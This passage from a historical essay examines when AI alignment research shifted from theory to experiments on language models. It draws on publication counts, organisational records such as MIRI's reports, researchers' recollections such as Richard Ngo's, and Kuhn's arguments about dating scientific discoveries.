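| Agent foundations, share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations, papers (calculated) | 6 | 8 |
| Interpretability, share of safety papers | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Interpretability, papers (calculated) | 19 | 417 |

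A topic's share of papers can fall because researchers abandon it or because other work grows faster. Agent foundations went from about six papers in the first of the six years to about eight in the last. The ten conferences accepted 37 such papers over the whole period, which leaves about 23 for the four years in between, or just under six a year.

Much of the fall in theory's share came from the growth of other work. If other safety research had stayed at its 2020 level of 28 papers a year, theory's share could have fallen to 0.6 per cent only if its output had shrunk to about one paper every six years. To keep its 17.6 per cent share, theory would have needed about 226 papers in 2025. Interpretability's share also fell, by more than 20 percentage points, while its output rose about twentyfold, so a falling share does not by itself show that researchers abandoned a field.

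At these conferences, other alignment work grew faster than theory. Theory's share of all accepted papers also fell, from about 0.09 per cent to 0.04 per cent. New researchers were entering the field in large numbers, and almost none of them published theory there.

The counts of theory papers are very small. Silva and Oduro mark years with fewer than 50 safety papers and warn that the shares in those years are unstable. In 2020, which had 34, sorting one paper differently would change the theory share by about three percentage points. They also checked their sorting with a second language model, which chose the same topic group for 85 per cent of a sample. A few errors could reverse counts of six and eight, so the figures can support a roughly level output but not a rise.

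Even so, more than four-fifths of the safety papers at these conferences in 2020 were outside agent foundations. About 94 per cent of the safety papers over the six years reported automated measurements. If most safety papers at these venues were ever theoretical, that was before the first year counted.

The count is more direct evidence about the turn to language models. Topics such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), alignment training and safeguards grew from 18 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 per cent in 2025, which Silva and Oduro link to the spread of chat systems. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent. Researchers who changed direction after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have needed a year or so to get papers accepted, so the timing is consistent with a response to ChatGPT. But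 the number of safety papers grew almost fivefold between 2020 and 2023, and some of that growth must have come from work that began before ChatGPT.

The result also depends on the definition of safety, which Silva and Oduro chose to match the risk policies of leading AI companies. They compared their labels with those of Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who had used a broader definition to classify papers from many of the same conferences. Silva and Oduro's model classified only 27.3 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's 1,882 safety papers as safety. It classified about a third as reliability and another third as general machine learning, including papers on conservative RL, which trains agents to be cautious about actions that their data do not cover. The count may therefore omit some safety work from the deep RL years, which would make the later growth look steeper than it was.

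### Theory on the Alignment Forum

Much alignment theory was never presented at a conference. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website opened in 2018 where alignment researchers publish essays, arguments and proofs. They added 707 papers from arXiv, where researchers post papers before or instead of peer review. The collection ends in March 2022, nearly two years after GPT-3 appeared.

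The researchers used a language model to turn each item's title and opening text into 768 numbers, so that similar texts received similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorted the items into five clusters. The researchers looked at who had written most in each cluster to choose its name, and checked the names against the most common words.

| Cluster | Items | Share of all items | Most that its top five authors could have written |
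|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% | 45% |
| Value alignment | 670 | 21% | 25% |
| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | 19% | 13% |
| Agent alignment (mostly RL) | 567 | 18% | 29% |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% | 18% |

Alignment foundations, the cluster closest to agent foundations, was the largest but not a majority, since tool alignment and agent alignment together had 1,160 items. But Kirchner and colleagues described foundations, value alignment and governance as theoretical, and by that grouping, theoretical work made up almost two-thirds of the collection. They also noticed that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv.

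"Theoretical" here covers more than theory-first work. Paul Christiano was among the most prolific authors on value alignment, and by 2022 much of his theory was about trained neural networks. The figures are also totals for all years, so they include old posts and would show a change later than yearly figures would. The clusters add up to 3,201 items, but the two sources together held only 2,845, and Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

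Stuart Armstrong wrote 154 items in the foundations cluster, and five people wrote up to 45 per cent of the cluster. Most forum items had one author or a small team, while some of the arXiv papers had more than 60 authors. A count of items therefore makes theory look larger than a count of researchers would. Still, a lot of theory-first work was appearing on the forum in the early 2020s, and Silva and Oduro did not cover that site.

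### How the corpus sets the date

A count of conference papers alone would show theory as a small minority by 2020, while a count of the forum and arXiv would show foundations as still the largest single topic in 2022. Both counts could be correct, because theorists and experimenters published in different places.

Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals and preprints. Extending their method back to 2014 would omit MIRI's 2015 workshop paper on machines that accept correction, its agent-foundations agenda, which appeared in a book in 2017, and two preprints, *Concrete Problems* and the 2018 paper on reward modelling. The count would still include the Atari and robot experiments, which appeared in the 2017 proceedings of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Alignment research would therefore seem to begin with deep RL.

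| Count | What it covers | Years | Main result | Place of theory-first work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Search results from three databases | 1985–2019 | Rise since 2015 | Almost none |
| Toner and Acharya | Eight citation clusters | Growth shown mainly for the 2010s | Robustness takes off around 2017 | No category |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers | To November 2023 | Rise since 2016 | A few papers |
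| ETO | About 30,000 articles | 2017–2022 | Output roughly quadruples | No category |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment Forum and arXiv | To March 2022 | Foundations is the largest of five clusters | 31% of items |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Sharpest rise in 2023–2024 | 17.6% falling to 0.6% of safety papers |

A series of counts also cannot date a change that happened before it began. Silva and Oduro's series begins four years after *Concrete Problems* and three years after the Atari experiments, so it cannot show a turn to experiment in 2016 or 2017. They can compare the years before and after ChatGPT, but have only one year that is wholly or partly before GPT-3. Kirchner and colleagues found that output on the Alignment Forum and arXiv together rose from fewer than 20 items a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Part of that rise must reflect the forum's opening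 in 2018, which gave researchers a new place to post.

Errors in data collection can also create an apparent turning point. In Kirchner and colleagues' original data, the number of alignment papers on arXiv dropped sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. The researchers had built their list by extending a 2020 bibliography by hand, and suspected that they had missed newer papers. A reader who didn't know this could have concluded that researchers stopped writing papers just before GPT-3 and moved to the forum.

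To check, they trained a program on the 707 papers on their list and 1,679 others that those papers cited. Given one paper from each set, the program scored the alignment paper higher about 75 per cent of the time. They then ran it on the papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added the 4,621 that scored above a cut-off. The fall after 2019 disappeared, and arXiv papers now increased as rapidly as forum posts. The fall was almost certainly a mistake in collection, but the exact size of the rise depends heavily on an imperfect program and on the cut-off, because the correction added more than six times as many papers as the original list contained.

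A more recent count has a similar gap at its start. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025 into more than 300 topics. It reports that safety and robustness had some of the steepest growth curves, and that more than 200 papers on preference alignment came out in 2025. But it includes only 264 papers from the core machine-learning conferences in 2020, against 4,703 in 2021. Silva and Oduro found 3,669 papers for 2020 at just three of those conferences, so most of that year's papers are missing.

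In this collection, a topic that always made up 1 per cent of core machine-learning papers would go from about three papers to 47 in one year, without any change in researchers' interests. Xue and colleagues' main growth measure compares 2025 with 2023, so the gap does not affect it, though their 2025 totals are also incomplete. Their evidence that safety research grew recently is sound enough, but their curves are not a reliable measure of growth from 2020.

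### Testing for a sudden break

If the field changed suddenly, the share of experimental papers should jump from one steady level to a higher one at the time of the event. If it changed gradually, the share should follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again once there is little theory left to displace.

Odds make the two shapes easier to tell apart. If p is the share of experimental papers, the odds are p/(1 − p), which is simply the number of experimental papers divided by the number of theory papers. The usual S-shaped curve is

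p(t) = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(t − m))]

where t is the year, m is the majority date and k sets how steep the curve is. The odds are then exp(k(t − m)), so they grow by the same factor every year. In a step, they stay level, jump once and stay level again. The following numbers are invented, and the smooth version has odds that triple every year.

| Invented year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
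| Smooth change: share of experimental papers | 4% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| Smooth change: odds | 1/27 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Step: share of experimental papers | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Step: odds | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With a real series, a researcher would fit both shapes to the yearly counts and compare how closely each fits, allowing for the random variation expected with that number of papers. A researcher who tries every year as the date of the step and keeps the one that fits best will often find a break in a series that has none. A fair test of whether ChatGPT's release marked the turn would set the date at November 2022, perhaps with an allowance for publication delay, before looking at the data.

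A short series of yearly counts often cannot show whether a change was sudden or gradual. Suppose that machine learning's share of alignment papers over five years was 10, 10, 50, 90 and 90 per cent. A sudden jump from 10 to 90 per cent halfway through the third year would produce exactly these numbers, because half of that year's papers came out before it. A steep S-shaped curve, with odds that grow ninefold each year, would give 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99 per cent. The two differ only in the first and last years, by about nine percentage points, which is fewer than three papers in a field that publishes 30 a year.

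Silva and Oduro's series on theory has six yearly points, and experiments were already far ahead of theory at the first. The series is therefore like the last three years of the invented table, where the smooth curve gives 75, 90 and 96 per cent and the step gives 90 per cent every year. The first year has only 34 papers, too few to tell a smooth curve from a step.

Their figures for safety as a share of all accepted papers are a better guide to the timing, although they measure the growth of safety research, not the balance between theory and experiment. The odds that an accepted paper was about safety grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year between 2020 and 2023, then by 2.8 in 2024 and 1.6 in 2025. This looks like steady growth with a jump in 2024.

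However, this calculation assumes that safety's share of AI papers could eventually reach 100 per cent. If it levels off at 7 per cent, the odds have to be calculated against that ceiling, and the yearly factors become 1.5, 4.9 and 7.5. Growth then speeds up in both 2024 and 2025, so 2024 no longer stands out as a single jump. The ceiling is unknown, and six yearly data points are too few to estimate it.

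A better test would count publications from about 2012 onward across the forum, workshops, preprints and conferences. It would sort each item into theory or experiment, and each experiment by the kind of system studied. Even then, the result for 2016 would probably be uncertain because the field was so small. If a year had 20 items and the true experimental share was one half, chance alone could put the measured share anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent.

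## Organisations, staff and recollections

Researchers can usually work only on what somebody will fund, so the dates when organisations opened, hired and changed their plans help to show when both changes happened. They are less useful for explaining why. Participants' recollections give reasons, but most of the writers were recalling events from several years earlier and had a personal interest in how those events were described.

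### New employers and head counts

OpenAI opened in December 2015. John Schulman, who was there from the beginning, co-wrote *Concrete Problems* six months later. The University of California, Berkeley, opened its Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Christiano's Alignment Research Center and Anthropic followed in 2021, the year after GPT-3. In 2023, after ChatGPT, OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning systems much smarter than people, and the British government opened an AI Safety Institute.

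The Alignment Research Center opened in the middle of the turn to language models but began with theory about trained neural networks, so an organisation's opening date does not show what kind of work its staff went on to do.

Head counts would be better evidence if somebody had made one every year and separated theorists from experimenters. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post of early 2023, repeats an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers, which its author considered plausible if counted generously. The estimate does not separate the two groups, so it cannot show when experimenters became the majority. The author guessed that at least 100,000 people worked on machine learning and AI, or about 300 for each safety researcher. At OpenAI, about seven of roughly 400 staff were on the scalable alignment team, which worked on supervising systems whose output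 people cannot easily check.

MIRI grew while OpenAI was moving human feedback from games to text. At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten researchers in two years. By December 2019, it had added eight, with a ninth due in February, and had doubled its research team (MIRI 2019), which implies growth from about eight people to about sixteen. That is roughly twice the size of OpenAI's scalable alignment team three years later. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had other people working on safety, but it suggests that MIRI was not short of recruits before 2020.

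### MIRI's reports after 2017

Most of the new staff joined to build software rather than prove theorems. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, explained that MIRI was now building software to test its researchers' intuitions. Until then, MIRI had only known how to speed up its research by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician, but the new projects could also use good engineers. MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, and its staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

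In this experimental work, MIRI's researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the long series of small adjustments by which developers usually train neural networks. They wanted a foundation that people could understand from the start, though Soares did not expect it to classify pictures of cats any time soon. He pointed to evolution as a warning, since it selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. He feared that gradient descent might likewise produce a capable system whose internal aims differed from the ones its builders had trained it for.

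Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He was confused about infinity at ten but not at twenty, because mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could learn. MIRI's experiments were meant to clear up similar confusions about optimisation and goals. While working on them, Soares also solved the original version of the successor problem from the 2014 agenda. He said a paper on it would come soon, or at least eventually.

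MIRI began experimenting in 2017 but did not turn to machine learning as other experimenters had. Classifying organisations only by the year their alignment theorists began writing code would therefore put MIRI in the wrong group.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares judged that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was slow progress, since he thought the field had to finish its work before AGI arrived. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments.

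Donors were still strongly supporting MIRI, the field's main theoretical institute, seven months after GPT-3 appeared. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and by December it had received about $6.4 million, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. It was not running out of money and held no formal fundraiser that winter. However, much of the money paid for its unpublished software work rather than theory-first research.

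MIRI did not expect its next projects to resemble what was popular elsewhere. Its leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals even after their own failure.

MIRI's public research in 2020 was more mixed. Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner considers. Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, surveyed the 11 leading proposals for building safe advanced AI through prosaic alignment, and called the survey probably his biggest project of the year. So at least one MIRI researcher was working on theory about trained networks while his colleagues continued with agent foundations.

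In a 2024 mission and strategy update, MIRI, the most prominent employer of theory-first researchers, recalled the failure of the 2017 programme and gave policy and public outreach priority over research. One reader welcomed the decision but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could make the change. MIRI never moved its main effort to language models.

The agent foundations researchers carried on elsewhere. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, calls them MIRI's former team in his post *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (February 2026). He praises their work but says most of the field's money and jobs are in the part of the safety community linked to effective altruism, which he considers strongly sceptical of agent foundations. The point of no return at MIRI therefore seems to fall between the end of 2020 and 2024. Dating it for the whole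 field would require records from other employers and funders.

### What ChatGPT changed

Alignment researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were already working on language models when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 with human feedback and released InstructGPT. Anthropic had begun with a text assistant in 2021. Geoffrey Irving was leading DeepMind's scalable alignment team in July 2022. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), an episode of the AXRP podcast, he discussed three papers he had co-written. One used language models to find faults in other language models, another trained a model to support its answers with quotations, and the third was about measuring how uncertain a reward model is.

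ChatGPT came partly out of this work. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, traces it to WebGPT, a project in which Schulman and others let a GPT model browse the web. Schulman had argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and Ngo remembers that this argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. One of them was Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the TruthfulQA test. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web browsing.

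ChatGPT mostly changed how much money and attention alignment research received. Ngo credits the launch with bringing many billions of dollars into AI as a whole, though possibly little of that went to alignment. A few months later, the scalable alignment team made up less than 2 per cent of OpenAI's staff.

Funding also reached some kinds of alignment work more easily than others. A commenter on *What just happened?*, who belongs to the research group ACS, recalls a retreat in early 2023 at which members discussed how to get more out of language models, for example by giving them somewhere to write down intermediate steps. They decided not to publish these ideas, which might have made the models more capable, and continued their theoretical work on agents made up of other agents. The group then had trouble keeping people and raising money, and the commenter thinks it might have grown if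 it had chosen the other path. A member of the group is not a neutral source, but the account suggests that by then theory had become a difficult choice.

Alignment was still not widely known in the months after ChatGPT's release. On 22 February 2023, a speaker at Northwestern University's AI Journal Club, which normally discussed one paper a week, gave a general introduction to alignment instead. *AI Alignment*, the write-up of the talk, attributes this choice to limited awareness of the field, even among AI researchers. One club is a small sample, but its members might have been expected to be among the first to hear about alignment.

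*Diary of a Doomer*, a machine-learning professor's memoir, puts the growth of interest earlier. Its author remembers pragmatic safety research growing slowly for a few years and then surging from 2020, because GPT-3 had abilities that took specialised skill to bring out. Around that time, professors told students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time. From 2021, and more so in 2022, other professors began to approach the author with worries about human extinction. On this account, alignment's academic standing began to change before ChatGPT. However, the author attended many conferences and was known for working on the subject, so interested people would have sought the author out more than they would a journal club speaker, who would have met people without that interest.

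Ngo has another explanation for why language models improved the standing of alignment research. Before language models, he writes, machine-learning researchers expected to specify an agent's goal by writing its reward function. The idea of instructing an AI in ordinary words did not fit this picture. Alignment researchers used that idea and others, such as situational awareness, which means that a model knows it is a model and can tell, for example, when it is being tested. Language models made these ideas useful to everybody. Ngo thinks that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved into alignment research largely because he began to take situational awareness seriously after Cotra gave a talk about it at OpenAI.

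### Ngo's partial paradigm shift

Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* is the most detailed recollection of the change. Ngo also accuses alignment researchers of doing much to make AI more capable while describing their work as safety. He joined DeepMind in 2018, where he was a research engineer, according to AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). He joined OpenAI in 2021 and has since left. He now thinks that agent foundations is a promising way to align neural networks.

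Ngo dates "a partial paradigm shift towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach" to around the time when OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active in the field, with *Concrete Problems* as an early step. He calls the shift "partial" because he thinks Christiano never found a defensible research strategy for prosaic alignment, not to indicate how many people changed their work.

Ngo thinks Christiano left out a third option when he contrasted prosaic alignment with the view that researchers must understand intelligence much better before they build AGI. In this option, companies build AGI from neural networks without understanding intelligence, and researchers then use a better theory of intelligence to align it. Ngo now favours that approach. Because it had no obvious place in Christiano's division, theorists seemed to be working only for people who wanted to build AGI some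 other way.

Ngo places an intermediate stage around 2018, when researchers were discussing several ways of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. In Christiano's iterated amplification, many systems that imitate a person work together on problems too hard for any one of them. In Irving's debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. A third method, recursive reward modelling, came from the 2018 agenda. Ngo thinks the researchers soon left these ideas behind and did engineering on RLHF that someone interested only in capability would also have done. The 2019 paper on GPT-2 does not quite fit this account, because Ziegler and colleagues presented their experiment as preparation for such supervision methods, although its results did not depend on them.

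Ngo's account also makes it harder to treat GPT-3 as separate from alignment research. He reports that Amodei pushed OpenAI to build larger language models partly because they would help with alignment. The journalist Karen Hao writes that Amodei told her in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving recalled that the group had struggled to make models obey instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

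If this is right, some of the people who turned to language models did so before GPT-3 and helped create it. Saying that GPT-3 caused the turn at OpenAI would then be misleading, although it could still have caused it elsewhere. Ngo believes that alignment was not the only motive and that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Sutskever and Alec Radford did most of the work on the original GPT, and OpenAI might have built larger models without any help from its safety researchers.

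### Why DeepMind turned later than OpenAI

The strongest part of Ngo's evidence is his account of DeepMind, where he worked for part of the period he describes. When he arrived in 2018, Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, had recently set up a technical safety team and a secretive AGI team. Both teams had trouble recruiting because most people at DeepMind took AGI less seriously than the teams did. The AGI team trained agents to control virtual bodies and worked for a while on Gaia, a large game world in which agents were supposed to develop intelligence by hunting and eating one another.

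As far as Ngo remembers, the only people at DeepMind working on language in 2018 and 2019 also used game-like environments. They trained characters to follow written instructions, using imitation and human feedback. Ngo worked on this in 2019 with Jan Leike and Miljan Martic, and says he was very unproductive. That year, researchers at OpenAI were also using human feedback, but to train GPT-2 to write text.

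Most people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI believed that a machine needed some kind of body to become generally intelligent. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, thought that language had limited value without "grounding" in the world it describes. Irving answered that the people who wrote the text were themselves grounded, so a model could learn much of what they knew from their writing. He had made this argument in a paper at OpenAI and repeated it to his new colleagues at DeepMind. He also knew that OpenAI had trained models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, though he couldn't say so openly.

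In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Hassabis later admitted that he had expected RL to be too easy a method to work. *What just happened?* presents the arrival of one researcher who had worked on language models at OpenAI as the decisive event at DeepMind. GPT-3 may have helped him persuade his colleagues, but the account does not separate its influence from his.

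| Organisation | When its alignment staff turned to language models | Evidence | What complicates the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2019 | The GPT-2 experiment with human feedback, published in September | Some staff had wanted larger language models before this |
| DeepMind | 2020 | Start of Gopher, in Ngo's recollection, and three papers discussed on AXRP by July 2022 | In 2019, agents in simulated worlds were already learning to follow written instructions |
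| Anthropic | 2021 | The company's first alignment paper, by Askell and colleagues | The company was new, so many of its founders had made the turn at OpenAI |
| MIRI | No general turn | Reports of 2018, 2020 and 2024 | Some staff wrote theory about trained networks |

Machine learning work on alignment spread between laboratories in large part because a few researchers changed employers. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, Amodei from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Leike from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and later to Anthropic. The field was small enough that such moves could change its direction, so the three laboratories are not independent cases of the same trend.

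### Accounts from people who disagree about the turn

By 2023, some defenders of mathematical work conceded that language models had led many people in AI safety to stop thinking about mathematics. They had no reason to exaggerate their own losses, so this is fairly strong evidence that the turn to language models had spread well beyond the laboratories. They argued that the shift was a mistake, or at least premature. They pointed out that experimental researchers were investigating problems that theorists had identified years earlier. They also thought that AGI might take longer than people feared, which would give theory time to produce results, and that methods good enough for AGI might fail on something much smarter.

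Yudkowsky, formerly the best-known advocate of agent foundations, thought there was too little time left for it to have a significant effect. This did not imply that experiments had shown the theory to be wrong. People could agree about the value of the mathematics and still disagree about funding it, because some expected to have decades and others did not.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to an earlier post in Ngo's series, puts the important evidence later than any of the usual dates. Its author, who calls part of the argument an "uninformed take", thinks that alignment was unusual because theorists made their arguments before anybody could run the experiments, which made the ideas hard to pass on to machine-learning researchers. The author names DeepDream, a program that filled pictures with dog-like shapes, as the first relevant experiment, and thinks that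 convincing evidence came only with the language models trained heavily with RL after 2024. Researchers had already been running alignment experiments for years, so the later date refers to when theorists could claim experimental support.

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a post from early 2026, the author reports becoming less worried over about five years, mainly because of the properties of language models. Such a change could easily happen gradually, without a single event causing it. It also suggests that language models changed how hard people thought alignment was, as well as which systems they studied.

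### Checking memories against documents

In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that a larger Interactive Agents group at DeepMind later took up the work on instruction-following characters and published a report. *December 2020 News* (2020), a monthly collection of links, lists "Imitating Interactive Intelligence" by a group of that name and quotes a summary about agents that imitate human action and language. This supports Ngo's memory of what the project was, but not his broader recollection that nobody at DeepMind did other work on language in 2018 and 2019, which he qualified with "if I recall correctly".

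Ngo also says that he and others pushed alignment researchers to explain themselves in the terms of machine learning, which he now calls a mistake. While at OpenAI, he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he was trying to understand the alignment problem better and then explain it to people in machine learning. He was describing his current work and had no reason to fit it into a later account, so the interview is good evidence that he remembers his own aims accurately.

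Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's impact, and that training by imitation on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Ngo replies that OpenAI found people preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger, and says this GPT-3 had already been trained by imitation. That last claim is also wrong, because the small model in the 2022 paper beat the ordinary GPT-3, which had no such training. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation. Ouyang and colleagues found that imitation alone produced much of the gain, which gives Christiano's argument some support. Ngo's other example, an early Microsoft chatbot that he says behaved erratically without RLHF, is a single case.

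Christiano helped to develop RLHF and has a reason to play down any harm it did, while Ngo's argument is stronger if the method did a lot of harm. These interests could affect which comparisons they remember and how they read them, even if both are honest. Ngo acknowledges that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he once voted down a post criticising people who worked at AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, after readers pointed him to other evidence.

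Organisations also simplify their histories. MIRI kept working on agent foundations after 2017, although a later MIRI post, which says it "went all-in" on its 2017–2020 research directions, suggests otherwise. In 2018 Soares wrote that researchers were studying those problems in parallel with the new work, and the 2020 report describes the new directions as the largest of several programmes. "Went all-in" fairly describes where the leaders put their hopes, but not what everybody at MIRI was doing.

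The people who write such histories are also unrepresentative. Ngo's readers know his name partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, as the commenter from ACS pointed out to him. People who refused to join a lab in 2018, or who kept an idea about language models private, get little credit and are less likely to be asked for their recollections. The published recollections therefore come disproportionately from people who turned to machine learning, and probably make the shift look more complete than it was.

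## How the choice of date makes the change look sudden or gradual

Historians have long had trouble dating changes in science. They disagree about when physicists gave up the idea that energy is continuous, and one historian concluded that the discovery of oxygen has no exact date. Anyone who dates alignment research's turn to experiment or to language models faces similar choices, which largely determine whether the change looks sudden.

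### Why the discovery of oxygen has no exact date

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, remarked that the more historians learn about the discovery of oxygen, the harder they find it to say when it happened. His chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* explains why. The Swedish apothecary C. W. Scheele made the first fairly pure sample, but published too late to influence anyone. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected the gas that red oxide of mercury gives off when heated, and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed burning things released. Antoine Lavoisier also took the gas for ordinary air in 1775, and recognised it as a separate gas only by 1777. Even then he thought it contained caloric, a supposed substance of heat that some chemists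 believed in until the 1860s.

Kuhn argues that discovering a new kind of thing means finding out both that it exists and what it is. Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774 without knowing what it was, and Lavoisier's idea of it was still partly wrong in 1777. Historians can set an earliest and a latest date for such a discovery, but any exact date between them is arbitrary. The two dates may be only weeks apart, as with X-rays. Wilhelm Roentgen noticed an unexpected glow on a screen in November 1895 and investigated it for seven weeks before announcing his discovery.

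The turn to language models likewise happened between two dates, the GPT-2 experiment in 2019 and 2021, when research agendas changed to reflect it. GPT-3 came out in between, which may be why 2020 is a popular date, but by Kuhn's reasoning no single day in the interval is the right one.

In *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Samuel Schindler points out that Kuhn never said how correct a discoverer has to be. Kuhn denied Priestley the discovery because his idea of the gas was wrong, but Lavoisier's idea was also partly wrong. The same question arises about 2016. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues correctly saw that alignment researchers could experiment on trained systems, but they expected relatively little harm from systems that only advise people. A historian who requires only the right method can date the discovery to 2016, but one who also requires the right systems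 has to choose a later year.

Schindler also separates surprise discoveries from predicted ones, which are easier to date because scientists know what they are looking for. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012 and 2013. The positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, was a discovery of both kinds. Carl Anderson found it in 1932 without much help from theory, while Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini found it using an equation that predicted it.

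How sudden the change seemed when ChatGPT came out probably depended on what people already knew. OpenAI's alignment staff had been training systems with human feedback for five years, so the method did not surprise them, though the public's reaction may have. People who had never heard of alignment encountered the problem and the method together, in one product. The two groups would disagree about how suddenly things changed, but both could be describing their own experience accurately.

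Kuhn also denied that the discovery of oxygen caused the revolution in chemistry by itself. Lavoisier had left a sealed note with the French Academy in 1772 recording his belief that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere, and Priestley's gas made that suspicion more definite. GPT-3 may have affected some alignment researchers in a similar way, since Christiano had argued four years earlier that people might build AGI with known methods. Starting the story in 2020 leaves out this preparation and makes the change look more abrupt than it was for the people involved.

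### Planck in 1900 or Einstein in 1906

Kuhn later caused a dispute by moving the accepted date of a revolution. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for how strongly a hot, closed cavity radiates at each frequency. To derive it, he imagined tiny electrical oscillators in the walls and asked in how many ways they could share a given amount of energy. He divided the energy into equal elements of size ε = hν, where ν is the oscillators' frequency and h is a new constant of nature. If N oscillators share P elements, the number of ways is

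W = (N + P − 1)! / [(N − 1)! × P!]

With two oscillators and three elements, W = 4! / (1! × 3!) = 4, because the oscillators can hold 3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 3 elements.

The usual reading was that each oscillator's energy could only be 0, ε, 2ε and so on. The historian Martin Klein defended this reading, which dates the quantum's entry into physics to 14 December 1900, when Planck presented his derivation in a lecture. In *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* (1978), Kuhn argued that Planck had used the energy unit ε only for counting, so an oscillator counted under 2ε could have any energy between 2ε and 3ε. Planck was adapting a paper on gases in which Ludwig Boltzmann had counted in both ways and reached the same expression, so we can't tell from the formula alone which reading Planck had in mind.

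The second part of *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity, 1894-1912* places the emergence of the quantum between 1905 and 1912. On Kuhn's account, Albert Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest were the first physicists to see, in about 1906, that energy had to come in steps. Planck did not publicly accept this until 1909. Kuhn's main evidence was lectures Planck published in 1906, which describe oscillators whose energy lies between two steps. Klein replied that by 1906 Planck might have been retreating from a bolder position.

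The 2019 experiment on GPT-2 can similarly be read as the last in a line of experiments that began with games or the first in a line about language. Its formulas are nearly the same as those used in 2017, so comparing them cannot settle which reading is right, because that depends on what the researchers thought they were doing.

When Kuhn moved the start of the quantum revolution to 1906, he also changed what kind of event it was. In 1962 he had written that revolutions follow a crisis, a period when scientists repeatedly fail to solve an important problem and lose confidence in their methods. Potters reports in *Opening up HPS-debates* that several critics, including the historian Adam Timmins, objected that there was no sign of a crisis before 1906 and no sudden switch in that year. Timmins thought the real crisis emerged only around the Solvay conference of 1911.

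The historian of physics Peter Galison proposed a third reading in *Kuhn and the Quantum Controversy*. He thought that Planck was busy with other problems in 1900 and gave little thought to whether energy was continuous. Planck could not say what his oscillators were, so Galison doubted that it made sense to call Planck's work either classical or quantum physics. He blamed the disagreement partly on Kuhn's habit of looking for a consistent set of beliefs behind each scientist's work. A historian who assumes that everybody had one consistent world view before a change and another after it is bound to see a jump.

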